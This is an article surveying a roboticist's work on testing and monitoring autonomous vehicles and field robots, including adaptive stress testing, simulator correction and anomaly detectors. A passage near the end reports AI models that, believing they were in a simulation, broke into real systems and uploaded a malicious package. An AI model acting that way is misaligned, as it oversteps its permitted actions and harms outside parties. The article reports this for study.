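# Katherine Driggs-Campbell's stated views on verifying and trusting autonomous systems

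## Her career and her public statements on trustworthy autonomy

Katherine Driggs-Campbell is a roboticist and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she runs the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab. She studies human-robot interaction, or how autonomous machines can work near people without hurting them or getting in their way. The lab works on self-driving cars, farm robots, and robots that move through crowds or share factory work with people, according to the university news article *Driggs-Campbell receives Early Academic Career Award in Robotics and Automation* (Wyllie, 2023). Since 2017 she has also written and spoken about what would make such machines trustworthy. Roughly, she holds that engineers should look for a machine's likely failures before release, that the machine should detect problems while it runs, and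 that its design should start from the people around it.

### From drivers to failures

Driggs-Campbell completed her doctorate at Berkeley in May 2017 under the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy, according to the CV she posts online. Most of her papers from her doctoral years deal with how people drive and how a car might predict what they will do next. One joint paper from 2014 already has "verification" in its title, though it refers to verifying the behaviour of human drivers.

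From June 2017 to the end of 2018, she was a postdoctoral researcher with Mykel Kochenderfer in Stanford's aeronautics and astronautics department. Her work on finding failures in simulation began there. She moved to Illinois in January 2019 and became an associate professor in 2025. With her colleague Sayan Mitra, she developed a course called Principles of Safe Autonomy, on building the full software of a self-driving vehicle and analysing its safety.

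### Four terms and one crosswalk

Mitra described a self-driving car in simple terms in *Do self-driving cars have a future in Illinois?*, a radio discussion on Illinois Public Media. The car looks, decides and acts about a hundred times a second. It decides using a policy, which is a rule that turns sensor data into steering and braking. The policy is often a trained neural network.

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification, by proof where possible. Suppose the car's policy is to brake when it detects a pedestrian, and the specification is "never enter the crosswalk while someone is on it". If the car approaches at 10 metres per second and takes half a second to react, it covers 5 metres before braking. If it then slows at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 10 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). So an engineer can prove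 that the car stops in time whenever it detects the pedestrian from more than 15 metres away.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the cameras will detect a pedestrian at 15 metres on a wet night, or whether the brakes can achieve that deceleration on ice. Validation means gathering evidence on whether the system behaves acceptably in the conditions it will actually meet. Mitra cited a 2025 study of about 56 million miles of driverless travel, which found 85 percent fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have had, but added that the miles came from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so they are poor evidence about driving in a Chicago winter.

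Runtime monitoring happens during the drive. A separate program might detect that the camera image has turned murky, or that the car is slowing less than the proof assumed, and then reduce speed or call for a human. This covers cases where the proof's assumptions fail in a way that testing didn't reveal.

### Early statements, 2017 to about 2018

Readers have to piece together her views from short texts. The strongest evidence is her own web pages, her thesis, a 2017 research abstract and her quoted words in university articles. Abstracts of her talks are nearly as strong, since speakers normally write their own. News items on the lab's site are brief, and anyone in the group could have written them. Joint papers are the weakest evidence of her personal opinions, because her students are the lead authors on many of them and a student may well have written what the introduction says about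 trust.

The abstract of her thesis, *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy*, is the earliest clear statement of her views. In it, she calls for interactive systems that are predictable, make robust decisions, and are trustworthy "to improve cooperation and interaction". She treats trust mostly as a relationship between a person and a machine that must anticipate each other, and her evidence for it comes from user studies in a motion simulator. The abstract doesn't mention searching for failures.

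Its main technical idea does have a safety purpose. Control engineers have long used the reachable set, which is every state a system could reach within a given period. For a human driver, the strict version soon becomes useless because a person could swerve almost anywhere within a few seconds, so a cautious car would have to treat the whole road as blocked. The thesis builds an "empirical" reachable set from data on what drivers do, which keeps the prediction narrow enough to act on over longer periods. However, a driver who does something absent from the data may end up outside the set. One use she gives is a semi-autonomous car that takes over from its driver as little as possible.

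The thesis also examines how much information the car should give its driver. It measures the flow of information between the two and finds a strongly concave relationship with performance. Each extra piece of information helps less than the one before, so the interface designer's task is to find the best amount.

Later in 2017, in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomy*, an abstract for a Stanford event for early-career researchers, Driggs-Campbell (2017) argued that automation would arrive gradually, through steps such as the active safety systems already on sale, and that autonomous cars would have to share the road with human drivers. The cars would therefore need accurate models of human behaviour, and she wanted those models to rest on few assumptions and to follow the data without a fixed formula for how people drive. She discussed similar topics that October on the TWIML AI podcast, in the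 episode *Modeling Human Drivers for Autonomous Vehicles with Katie Driggs-Campbell* (2017), whose description mentions her methods of collecting data and the social nuances of driving.

This argument has held up well. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, now runs cars among human drivers in several American cities, and Mitra considers how that mix affects other road users' accidents the main open question.

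On her University of Illinois research page, Driggs-Campbell wrote that before autonomous systems reach the public, "we must have a good understanding of where their vulnerabilities are" and of how likely they are to fail. Her reason is that systems like self-driving cars have very rare failures with severe consequences, and ordinary testing is bad at finding them. The page is undated, but it mentions software planned for early 2019, so the text is probably from 2018.

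To be 95 percent confident that a car makes a certain deadly mistake no more than once in 100 million miles, testers need about 300 million miles without the mistake. A car that made it exactly that often would have about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of driving that far without it. By the same reasoning, 56 million miles without a particular kind of failure would only support a rate below about one in 19 million miles. A large change to the software arguably means counting the miles again from zero.

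She gets around this with adaptive stress testing, in which a second program disturbs a simulated car until it finds the most likely failure. The method meets one of the two requirements in her sentence better than the other. It can find a weak spot quickly, but knowing the most likely way to fail doesn't give the total chance of failing, which adds up over every way the car could fail.

On the same page, she warns that learned decision rules still raise concerns "that make them unreliable for safety critical systems", and she describes work on training them to be more robust. She says people are hard to predict, but that a car can also use other drivers as sensors. For example, if the driver ahead brakes for no visible reason, there may be a pedestrian out of view. She wants machines that copy what people do well and make up for their shortcomings "with safety guarantees".

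### The "Fantastic Failures" talks

She began to mention failure in her titles in 2020. Her CV lists seven talks titled "Fantastic Failures and Where to Find Them", with varying subtitles.

| Date | Venue | Subtitle |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Robotics: Science and Systems, workshop on robust autonomy | none listed |
| October 2020 | Runtime Verification conference | Designing Trustworthy Autonomy |
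| December 2020 | C3.ai workshop on safe autonomy | none listed |
| October 2021 | MIT Robotics Seminar | Considering Safety as a Function of Structure |
| December 2021 | NeurIPS workshop on machine learning for driving | Designing Safe, Robust Autonomy |
| June 2022 | Stanford AI Safety Seminar | Considering Safety as a Function of Structure |
| October 2023 | ErgoX Symposium | none listed |

(The CV gives the NeurIPS talk the same subtitle as the MIT and Stanford ones. The version in the table is from the conference's own listing for Driggs-Campbell (2021), in *Fantastic Failures and Where to Find Them*.)

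The abstract of her October 2020 keynote appears in the conference proceedings, *Runtime Verification* (2020). In it, she argued that autonomy will bring its benefits only if the algorithms work in real conditions, including when they are in or near failure. But for robots in general, she said, failing scenarios are "difficult to identify and characterize". She proposed learning from failures and using the structure of each application to find and classify them efficiently, and she promised to show her group's failures along with its successes.

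Driggs-Campbell had used the word "structure" since 2017, but by 2020 she meant more by it. In the 2017 abstract, she used it for regularities in how people and robots behave together. By 2020, she also used it for the task and the place, and for what these let an engineer predict about failure. News items that year from her group, the HCA Lab, already included both parts of her later argument: stress testing to find failures in simulation, and anomaly detection to catch them while a robot runs.

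### Matching the safety check to the setting

The 2022 Stanford talk has the fullest version of the argument. The online course catalogue Class Central has the talk's abstract and slide headings on its *Stanford Seminar* page. The talk's central claim is that different settings and tasks suit different ways of assessing safety, and that the amount of structure in a setting determines which one fits.

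She began with driving, which she called "reasonably structured". Roads have lanes, signals and rules of priority, so an engineer can define much of what counts as failure, such as hitting a pedestrian, in terms a computer can check. A program can then simulate the car at crossings and look for collisions. Nobody can examine every possible scenario, so the talk then focused on critical states, the moments that human experts watching from outside judge to be dangerous or decisive.

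Then she turned to highly unstructured environments where failure is hard to define, such as the crop fields where her group has worked. A robot driving between rows of plants harmlessly touches leaves all day, and a stalk that stops it may look much like one that bends out of the way, so a search program has no clean test for failure. Her answer was anomaly detection, which learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. The abstract calls this a "proxy" for identifying failures.

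Anomaly detection uses unusualness as a proxy for danger, but the two don't always coincide. Odd evening light may trip the alarm on a robot that is working properly. Missing a real failure is worse, and this can happen if the robot often got stuck while engineers were recording its "normal" runs, because getting stuck will then look normal. Anomaly detection doesn't require a list of failures, but it does depend on a good record of ordinary operation and some overlap between what is unusual and what is harmful.

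The two checks also happen at different times. Engineers run a failure search before release, when they can still change the design. The alarm on a field robot goes off when the robot is already among the plants, and someone or something then has to respond. A person who accepts everything she says about structure could still want both checks on the same machine.

Driving is less orderly than the contrast implies. In the radio discussion with Mitra, the Chicago reporter Violet Miller described a Waymo car in Texas that blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting, and a federal investigation into whether the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. A rule against passing a stopped school bus is easy to write. A rule against blocking an ambulance is harder, because a car can obstruct one without touching anything, and a search that looks only for collisions would score that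 drive as a success. The work of Driggs-Campbell's group also suggests that driving is less orderly, since her CV lists joint papers from 2023 and 2024 that apply anomaly detection to road traffic. The thesis therefore works better as a sliding scale than as a division of robots into two groups, and the phrase "a function of structure" fits a scale. The title of another keynote, from December 2022, includes semi-structured environments as a middle category: *Failure Identification for Semi- and Unstructured Robot Environments* (Driggs-Campbell, 2022).

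Her quoted remarks from these years are more general. In *Driggs-Campbell earns NSF CAREER research funding to enhance collaborative robotics* (Schmitt, 2022), she described her aim as balancing efficiency and safety, "guaranteeing reliable performance even in the presence of erratic human behavior". "Guaranteeing" is a strong word here, because any such guarantee needs some limit on how erratic people can be, just as the crosswalk proof needed its 15 metres. She added that her group cares a great deal about trying its work on real robots, where a wrong limit would show up.

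### On wider AI risk

Her CV lists two panels on broader subjects. The first, at an industry summit in January 2018, was on the main practical safety issues with AI products. At the second, in October 2023, she gave the robotics perspective on what the successes of generative AI mean for AI in general. No public record of her remarks at either panel has been found. None of the talk titles in the CV, which runs to September 2025, concerns AI alignment, extreme risk or regulation, but we can't infer her views on those subjects from their absence.

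Two items relate more closely to those debates. In 2025, she and two coauthors published a review of ways to detect hallucinations, meaning confident but baseless output, when large general-purpose AI models make decisions. In a February 2026 notice from her college, the Grainger College of Engineering (2026), she says there is no agreed standard or test for how safe driverless cars are compared with human drivers.

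## Searching for failures in simulation before deployment

Fatal driving failures are too rare for road tests to measure well, since the United States has only a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that good statistical evidence would require hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, according to an abstract that the security writer Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

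Testing in simulation removes the danger and most of the cost, but failures are still rare. If a car fails at one simulated crossing in a million, a program that picks crossings at random will run about a million for each failure it finds. In her early work at Stanford and Illinois, Driggs-Campbell worked on finding those failures faster.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Mykel Kochenderfer, Driggs-Campbell's postdoctoral mentor at Stanford, and his colleagues first used adaptive stress testing on aircraft collision-avoidance software, in work they published in 2015. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which Kochenderfer co-wrote, applied the method to cars. Driggs-Campbell later helped write the software toolbox for it.

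The method needs a simulator of the car and its surroundings that can reset to a starting scene, move time forward one step, and report whether a failure has happened. The tester does not need access to the simulator's internal workings. The tester defines failure in advance, for example as the car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian.

A second program, the adversary, controls the surroundings but not the car. In the crosswalk studies, it sets each pedestrian's acceleration in two directions at every step, along with four errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed. It learns by trial and error which sequences of disturbances score well.

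A run that ends in a failure has no final penalty. A run that reaches its time limit without one loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Near misses therefore score higher than wide ones, which guides the adversary towards failures. Each disturbance also lowers the score, and improbable ones lower it more, so the adversary learns to cause failures with the most probable disturbances it can.

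In the simplest version of the method, each disturbance's score is the logarithm of its probability. The learning program adds these scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If one crash takes three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.005 and scores about −5.3. Another crash with three steps of 0.1 each has a probability of 0.001 and scores about −6.9. The adversary therefore gets a higher reward for the first crash, even though it contains the least likely single step. Both crashes score far higher than a run with no crash.

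The car studies replaced the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average, relative to the usual spread. This changes the ranking a little, so "most likely failure" is approximate in these papers. If disturbances follow a bell curve, three at a distance of one each are about 20 times as likely as one at a distance of three and two that are exactly average, yet both sequences receive the same total penalty of three.

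### Finding crashes the car could have avoided

Many of the crashes the basic method finds are useless to an engineer. Often the most likely collision between a car and a pedestrian is one in which the pedestrian walks into a car that has already stopped. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this problem and to keep the search from finding the same crash repeatedly. Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer were the senior authors.

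Their first fix was to add a test of blame taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. The rules define a minimum safe gap and how each party must respond when the gap gets too small. For one car following another, the safe gap is the distance the rear car covers while reacting, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance.

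With the study's settings, a car travelling at 12.5 metres per second behind one travelling at 11.1 needs a gap of about 2.4 metres. Those settings assume no reaction time, because the simulated car had no delay. With a reaction time of half a second, the safe gap becomes about 9.7 metres. Whether the car was to blame can therefore depend on the settings, and Corso and colleagues tell industrial users to choose them with care.

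In the modified search, a crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run. The researchers trained an adversary with each scoring system on a scene with one pedestrian, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. Under the basic score, the car was blameless in the most common type of crash. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car as it slowed down. Under the modified score, the car behaved improperly in every recorded crash, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one of these crashes, the car never stopped for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it because of sensor noise.

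The second fix gave a bonus for crashes that differed from those already found. The researchers tested it with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures each time.

| Type of failure | Basic score | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures were useful, which is much better than none, but the pedestrian still caused the other 15. The researchers left combining the two fixes for later work. The bonus measures diversity by the distance between paths, which is a rough guide to causes. Two crashes on different parts of the crosswalk may come from the same sensor fault, and an engineer would want to count them once.

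### Using human judgment to guide the search

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023; first presented in 2021) dealt with a harder case, a car on a simulated three-lane highway. The adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles, and each could change lanes left or right, speed up, brake or carry on, which makes 390,625 possible combinations at every step. The researchers had no good way to work out how likely a combination was, because a lane change has no obvious "distance from average" and real drivers react to each other.

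They left probability out of the score and rewarded critical states instead, trying two definitions of "critical". The first used the car's own policy, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. A state was critical if the best action's estimated value was much higher than the average. A car boxed in at a safe distance is in a critical state under this definition, because every action except staying put would cause a crash, but a car that is about to crash whatever it does is not, because all its options are equally bad. In the experiment, this definition did only slightly better than a simple score based on the distance to the car ahead.

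For the second definition, people labelled moments from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. The network also estimated its own uncertainty, and when it was unsure, the score relied more on the distance to the car ahead. The median share of each crash run in which the car broke the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules rose in both starting set-ups, from 21 percent to 32 percent in one of them.

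People also judged more moments in these runs to be dangerous, but the search had been rewarded for finding such moments. The rule-breaking result is stronger evidence because the rules weren't part of the score. The distance-based score was also a tough comparison, since it should suit rules about safe gaps. The title calls the labellers domain experts, but the paper doesn't describe their expertise or report how much they agreed.

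After the researchers dropped probability, the search looked for crashes with a lot of bad driving in them, whether or not they were likely. That is useful for an engineer who wants to repair the policy. But on her research page, Driggs-Campbell had also asked for an understanding of how likely systems are to fail, which this version can't provide.

Both of these older studies used simple simulated traffic. The 2021 paper is the last one with failure search in its title on the HCA Lab's *Publications* page, which runs to 2025. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) applies the same general idea to AI assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. Its search uses each result to choose which questions to try next, and it found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. It didn't need a traffic model, but the search program and the main assistant under test both came from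 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 family, so they may share blind spots.

### When the search finds nothing

An adaptive search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Random testing is slow, but it puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 random runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate in the simulator is below about 1 percent. An adaptive search doesn't support that calculation, because the adversary chose the runs instead of drawing them from ordinary traffic. It may have used all 300 on a kind of crash that the car avoids well and missed another kind entirely.

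*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) pointed out a further problem with searches that use a learned guide. The situation that the guide rates as most dangerous may be hard to find, and the system may not fail there. The paper suggested drawing several random starting points, running the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating until the system fails. The randomness protects the search when the guide's predictions are badly wrong. A company could similarly spend part of its testing budget on random runs, to estimate the failure rate, and the rest on searching for failures to fix.

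### Correcting the simulator with real data

Searching for failures in simulation assumes that the simulator is accurate. Driggs-Campbell's group has also worked on simulator error, in a line of research led by Pulkit Katdare. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) uses a small amount of real data to correct a simulator's estimate of how well a robot would perform.

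They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to events that the simulator produces too rarely. Suppose a robot's gripper slips once in ten tries in the simulator but twice in ten in reality. Each simulated slip counts double, and each success counts for eight-ninths. The weighted slip rate matches the real one, so the researchers don't have to rebuild the simulator. They trained neural networks to estimate these weights from simulated and real data.

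The method multiplies the weights from every step, so small errors grow quickly over a long task. If each weight is 5 percent too high, the product after 100 steps is about 130 times too high. The researchers therefore kept to runs of around 100 steps. In their theory, the error in the weights also shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the error would take 16 times as much data.

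They tried the method on a real robot arm moving to five target positions. The arm's true score was −0.911, where closer to zero is better. The simulator predicted −1.181, about 30 percent off, and the corrected estimate was −1.095, about 20 percent off. Both predictions were too pessimistic, which is safer than being too optimistic, but the method doesn't guarantee that its errors will be in that direction.

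*Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) avoids the long multiplication by comparing how often the robot is in each situation overall, in the simulator and in reality. The method splits this comparison into a larger part, which can be learned directly from samples, and another part that is harder to learn but stays close to one if the simulator is good. On the robot arm, the method reduced the average squared error by about 60 percent compared with the uncorrected simulator. Three standard methods that used only the real data did worse than the simulator alone.

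The second method's accuracy dropped markedly in tests between pairs of simulators once the gap between the two passed 60 percent. The method also needs real data that covers the relevant situations well, and its results vary a lot from run to run.

Rare failures pose a more basic problem because importance sampling can only reweight events that the simulator produces. If black ice never occurs in the simulator, reweighting cannot account for it. The group's studies also estimated average performance on tasks where a mistake was harmless. Correcting a crash simulator the same way would require a few hundred real collisions, which nobody can collect. The group's approach works best when the simulator is already fairly good and the failure is fairly common.

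More recent results from other groups are mixed. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, although the simulated scores were slightly too high. The starting positions came from the range the simulator had trained on, so the result doesn't cover unusual ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the correlation with real trials ranged from −0.05 to 0.70. The lowest figure came from a policy that succeeded about 98 percent of the time, which left few failures for the simulator to predict. A car that is nearly ready for release also has few failures to predict.

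Car companies now rely on simulators that are AI models. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), Waymo uses one to generate events such as tornadoes and wandering elephants. Its competitor Waabi gives its simulator a 99.7 percent "realism score", based on how closely the same software's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former federal safety adviser, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate such models. Her objection is strong for rare events, because a simulator can score 99.7 percent on ordinary driving and still be wrong about the few seconds before a crash.

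### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

In February 2026, Driggs-Campbell said there is no agreed test for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. She was talking about judging the finished product. The Grainger College of Engineering reported her remark in one sentence, without her reasons. Evidence published since mostly supports her, although it also makes Waymo's cars look a good deal safer than human drivers.

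Waymo's own research found 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* in July 2026. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Driverless companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while many human drivers report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

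Only 22 percent of 736 crashes passed that test, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). About half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage.

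This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often in the four cities studied, but nobody could apply the same test to the next company. Unlike Waymo, its competitors don't publish their mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every report by hand won't be possible as fleets grow. The numbers for deaths are still small too, since human drivers would have had only two or three fatal crashes in 220 million miles.

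Crash statistics also become available only after the cars are on the road. Neither local permits nor federal rules require independent certification of a car's "driving competency" before then, according to Governing, a magazine on state and local government. On Illinois Public Media, Sayan Mitra, who teaches with Driggs-Campbell, contrasted this with aviation, in which he said an independent authority reviews flight software before anyone may use it. Josh Witkowski, a lobbyist for motorcyclists, said on the same programme that Waymo cars in Austin illegally passed school buses 20 times, and did so four more times after the company issued a fix. If that's right, it's a strong argument for repeating the search for failures after every fix.

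Adaptive stress testing could be part of a release test, but it wouldn't be a good way to compare different companies' cars. The adversary adapts to each car, so each would face different scenarios. A car with fewer failures might be safer, or the search might have missed more of its failures. A fair comparison would need a fixed set of scenarios or a random sample, but companies could train their cars to pass a fixed set.

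### Testing, proof and general AI models

Some AI researchers want stronger assurance than any test can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes that developers describe the world in a mathematical model, state what counts as safe, and produce a proof that the system meets that standard. Such a proof would cover every case in the model, including those a search would miss.

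A proof depends on its model just as a search depends on its simulator. If the model leaves out black ice, the proof doesn't cover it. Proofs also get harder as the model gets more detailed. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) see an advantage for testing here, and argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that their method can find failures in practice "without reducing scenario complexity". They say that autonomous systems are hard to validate because they deal with many other actors at once, under complicated policies, but that nobody can make such systems safe and reliable without validation. An engineer has to choose between a proof that covers a simplified model completely and tests that cover a more detailed one partially.

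Driggs-Campbell's work doesn't put her on either side. The 2019 study used formal driving rules to judge the results of a search. In 2025, she, Mitra and two colleagues published a paper on teaching formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs. Its title begins with the complaint "Too Theoretical and Nowhere Near Interesting", followed by a proposal for a software tool to motivate students. She evidently thinks the subject is worth teaching, but the paper doesn't show that she expects proofs to cover a whole car in traffic.

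An AI agent with internet access may be able to leave its test, a difficulty the highway study didn't have because its simulated cars couldn't leave the simulator. In September 2026, Anthropic described four such incidents in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents". Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly.

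Katdare and colleagues worried that a robot would perform differently once it left the simulator, whereas Anthropic's models caused real harm while in what they had been told was a simulation. For a system like that, testers have to check that the test is sealed off from the real world before looking for failures.

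## Detecting failures while a robot is running

Searching for failures requires a realistic simulator and a clear test for failure, and engineers have neither for a robot in a cornfield. Weeds and low leaves block the robot's sensors, its wheels slip on changing soil, and nobody can list in advance every way it might get stuck.

Streets have more rules, but things still happen there that no one planned for. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which rolled over her and stopped on top of her. In *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use this accident to argue that a car's safety depends largely on how it handles rare situations.

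Classifiers trained to sort situations into safe and unsafe tend to be overconfident about input unlike their training data, as Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter pointed out in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020). They instead used an anomaly detector that learned from a robot's own experience what passable ground looks like and treated anything else as suspect.

Driggs-Campbell's group builds monitors that run alongside a robot's navigation software. A reactive monitor uses current sensor data to detect failures that have already happened. A proactive monitor also uses the robot's plan to estimate whether following it will lead to failure. Reactive monitoring is easier, but by the time it detects a failure, the robot may have hit something or become stuck and need help.

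### Recognising a failure in a crop row

*Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (Ji, Vuppala and colleagues, 2020) describes a reactive monitor built for TerraSentia, a 15-kilogram robot that drives under the leaves between crop rows. The monitor sorts each moment into one of four classes, and each kind of failure has its own remedy.

| Class | Possible response | Share identified correctly |
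|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Carry on | 98.9% |
| Collision with the crop row | Reverse and plan a new path | 82.2% |
| Obstacle the robot can't cross | Call a person | 58.5% |
| Obstacle the robot can cross | Apply more motor power | 88.4% |

The robot's laser scanner gives 1,080 distance readings at a time, many of them noisy, while its wheels give only two speeds. A neural network compresses each scan into two numbers. It was trained to reconstruct the scan from those two numbers and also to identify the failure. One number came to represent the open space ahead and the other the direction of the crop rows, although nobody had programmed the network to extract either. A classifier then combines the two numbers with the wheel speeds and a few average distances.

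The monitor almost never classified a failure as normal driving. Most of its errors were in identifying the kind of failure, and it classified about a fifth of the impassable obstacles as ones the robot could drive over. Ji and colleagues suggest that the robot could push against any obstacle and call for help if it doesn't get through. That is reasonable for a light robot among corn stalks, but not for a car.

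### Predicting a failure from the planned path

*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced the group's next monitor, PAAD, which predicts failures. PAAD draws the navigation software's planned path as a line on a blank image, from the camera's point of view. A network combines this drawing with the camera picture and the laser scan, then estimates the probability of failure at ten points along the next 1.8 metres. At the robot's usual speed of 0.6 metres per second, that gives up to three seconds of warning. The network can also give more weight to one sensor when a leaf covers the other.

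Earlier methods used the planned speed and steering commands, which are very noisy in a field. When the researchers gave three of these methods the same camera picture with several different planned motions, each method's predictions stayed about the same. The predictions were based on the picture and not the plan, so the methods weren't really predicting what the robot's next move would do.

Ji and colleagues defined a failure as any state from which the robot can't continue its task without a person. Each time a supervisor had to step in during an ordinary test run, the recording gained a labelled failure with no extra work. This definition covers failures nobody thought to list, including ones without a collision, such as a robot slipping through a gap into the next row. However, failures are labelled this way only if the supervisor notices them.

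The researchers trained PAAD on five days of driving in corn fields and tested it on two other days. It scored 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. The best earlier method scored 0.57. The researchers then replayed recordings of another 1.3 kilometres of driving, in which people had stepped in 11 times.

| Monitor | Ordinary field: failures caught | False alarms | Weedy field: failures caught | False alarms |
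|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple laser rule | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | over 40 |
| Earlier camera method | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | over 40 |
| Earlier camera-and-laser method | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

PAAD was clearly the most usable of the four, although 11 failures is a small sample. The weedy stretch would take about 15 minutes at 0.6 metres per second, so PAAD's 15 alarms there average about one a minute. Because the test used recordings, the robot couldn't respond to any alarm. The test shows that PAAD can predict many failures, but not that stopping the robot would have prevented them.

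Ji and colleagues say false alarms are unavoidable when leaves block both sensors, and suggest the robot could move to get a better view. Andre Schreiber and three colleagues, including Driggs-Campbell, also addressed blocked sensors in *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023). Their network retains information from earlier moments, and it improved anomaly detection on field robots.

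### Monitoring a vehicle near pedestrians

*Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used a more formal method on a small electric car. Driggs-Campbell and Sayan Mitra were the senior authors. Their monitor calculates where the car could go and checks whether a pedestrian is likely to be there.

The program first guesses where the pedestrian is heading. It starts with 600 guesses, divided equally among three destinations, one across the car's path and one in each direction alongside it. It uses each guess to predict the pedestrian's next position, and gives more weight to guesses that come closer to the observed position. It then predicts a path to the destination with the most weight.

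Next, the monitor computes the car's reachable set, the idea Driggs-Campbell had adapted for human drivers in her thesis. It simulates the car from several possible starting points, because the car's exact position is uncertain, and widens each simulated path by a safety margin. If the resulting region overlaps the pedestrian's predicted path, which also has a margin, the car brakes. Predicting three seconds ahead takes about a tenth of a second.

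When the researchers replayed simulated drives, the car stayed inside the computed region between 92 and about 99 percent of the time, depending on the region's width and how far ahead it was computed. In indoor demonstrations, the real car braked for a pedestrian about to cross and drove past one walking alongside.

The monitor's weakness is that it checks only the pedestrian's most likely destination. If it puts the chance that someone will keep walking alongside at 55 percent and the chance that they will cross at 45 percent, it doesn't check the crossing. Du and colleagues tested only cases where the guess was right, and say that wrong guesses would make a monitor more necessary. Checking every reasonably likely destination would be safer, but the car would brake more often for people who never step into the road.

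### Combining detectors for road traffic

Both field-robot monitors were trained on recorded failures, which are easy to collect when a small robot gets stuck in corn. Car crashes are harder to collect, and no collection would cover every kind, so Ji and colleagues trained Xen, the driving ensemble, only on normal driving.

The work of Driggs-Campbell's group complicates her argument that the structure of a setting determines the right safety check. The group used examples of failure in the unstructured field, where she had said failure was hard to define, but not on the more structured road. How serious a failure is seems to matter as much as how easy it is to define.

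Xen combines three "experts" because each misses things the others can catch:

- The scene expert predicts the next video frame and reconstructs the movement and depth in the picture. It notices large changes, such as the car leaving the road, but can miss a small crash in the distance.
- The interaction expert learns how pairs of road users normally move relative to each other. It can flag two cars that are each moving smoothly but are about to collide.
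- The behaviour expert repeatedly predicts where each road user will go, and raises its score when those predictions disagree. It can flag a single car that starts to swerve.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, combines their scores. It moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading, so one odd frame has less effect.

The researchers tested Xen on 1,490 dashboard videos. Given a random abnormal frame and a random normal one, Xen scored the abnormal one higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best earlier method and 50 percent for guessing. Xen is still far from accurate enough to control the brakes by itself.

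Ji and colleagues also evaluated the methods more strictly than earlier papers had. Those papers rescaled the anomaly scores within each video so that the highest was always 1, which in effect assumed that every video contained an anomaly. Scores can't be rescaled this way while a car is on the road, because the rest of the drive hasn't happened yet.

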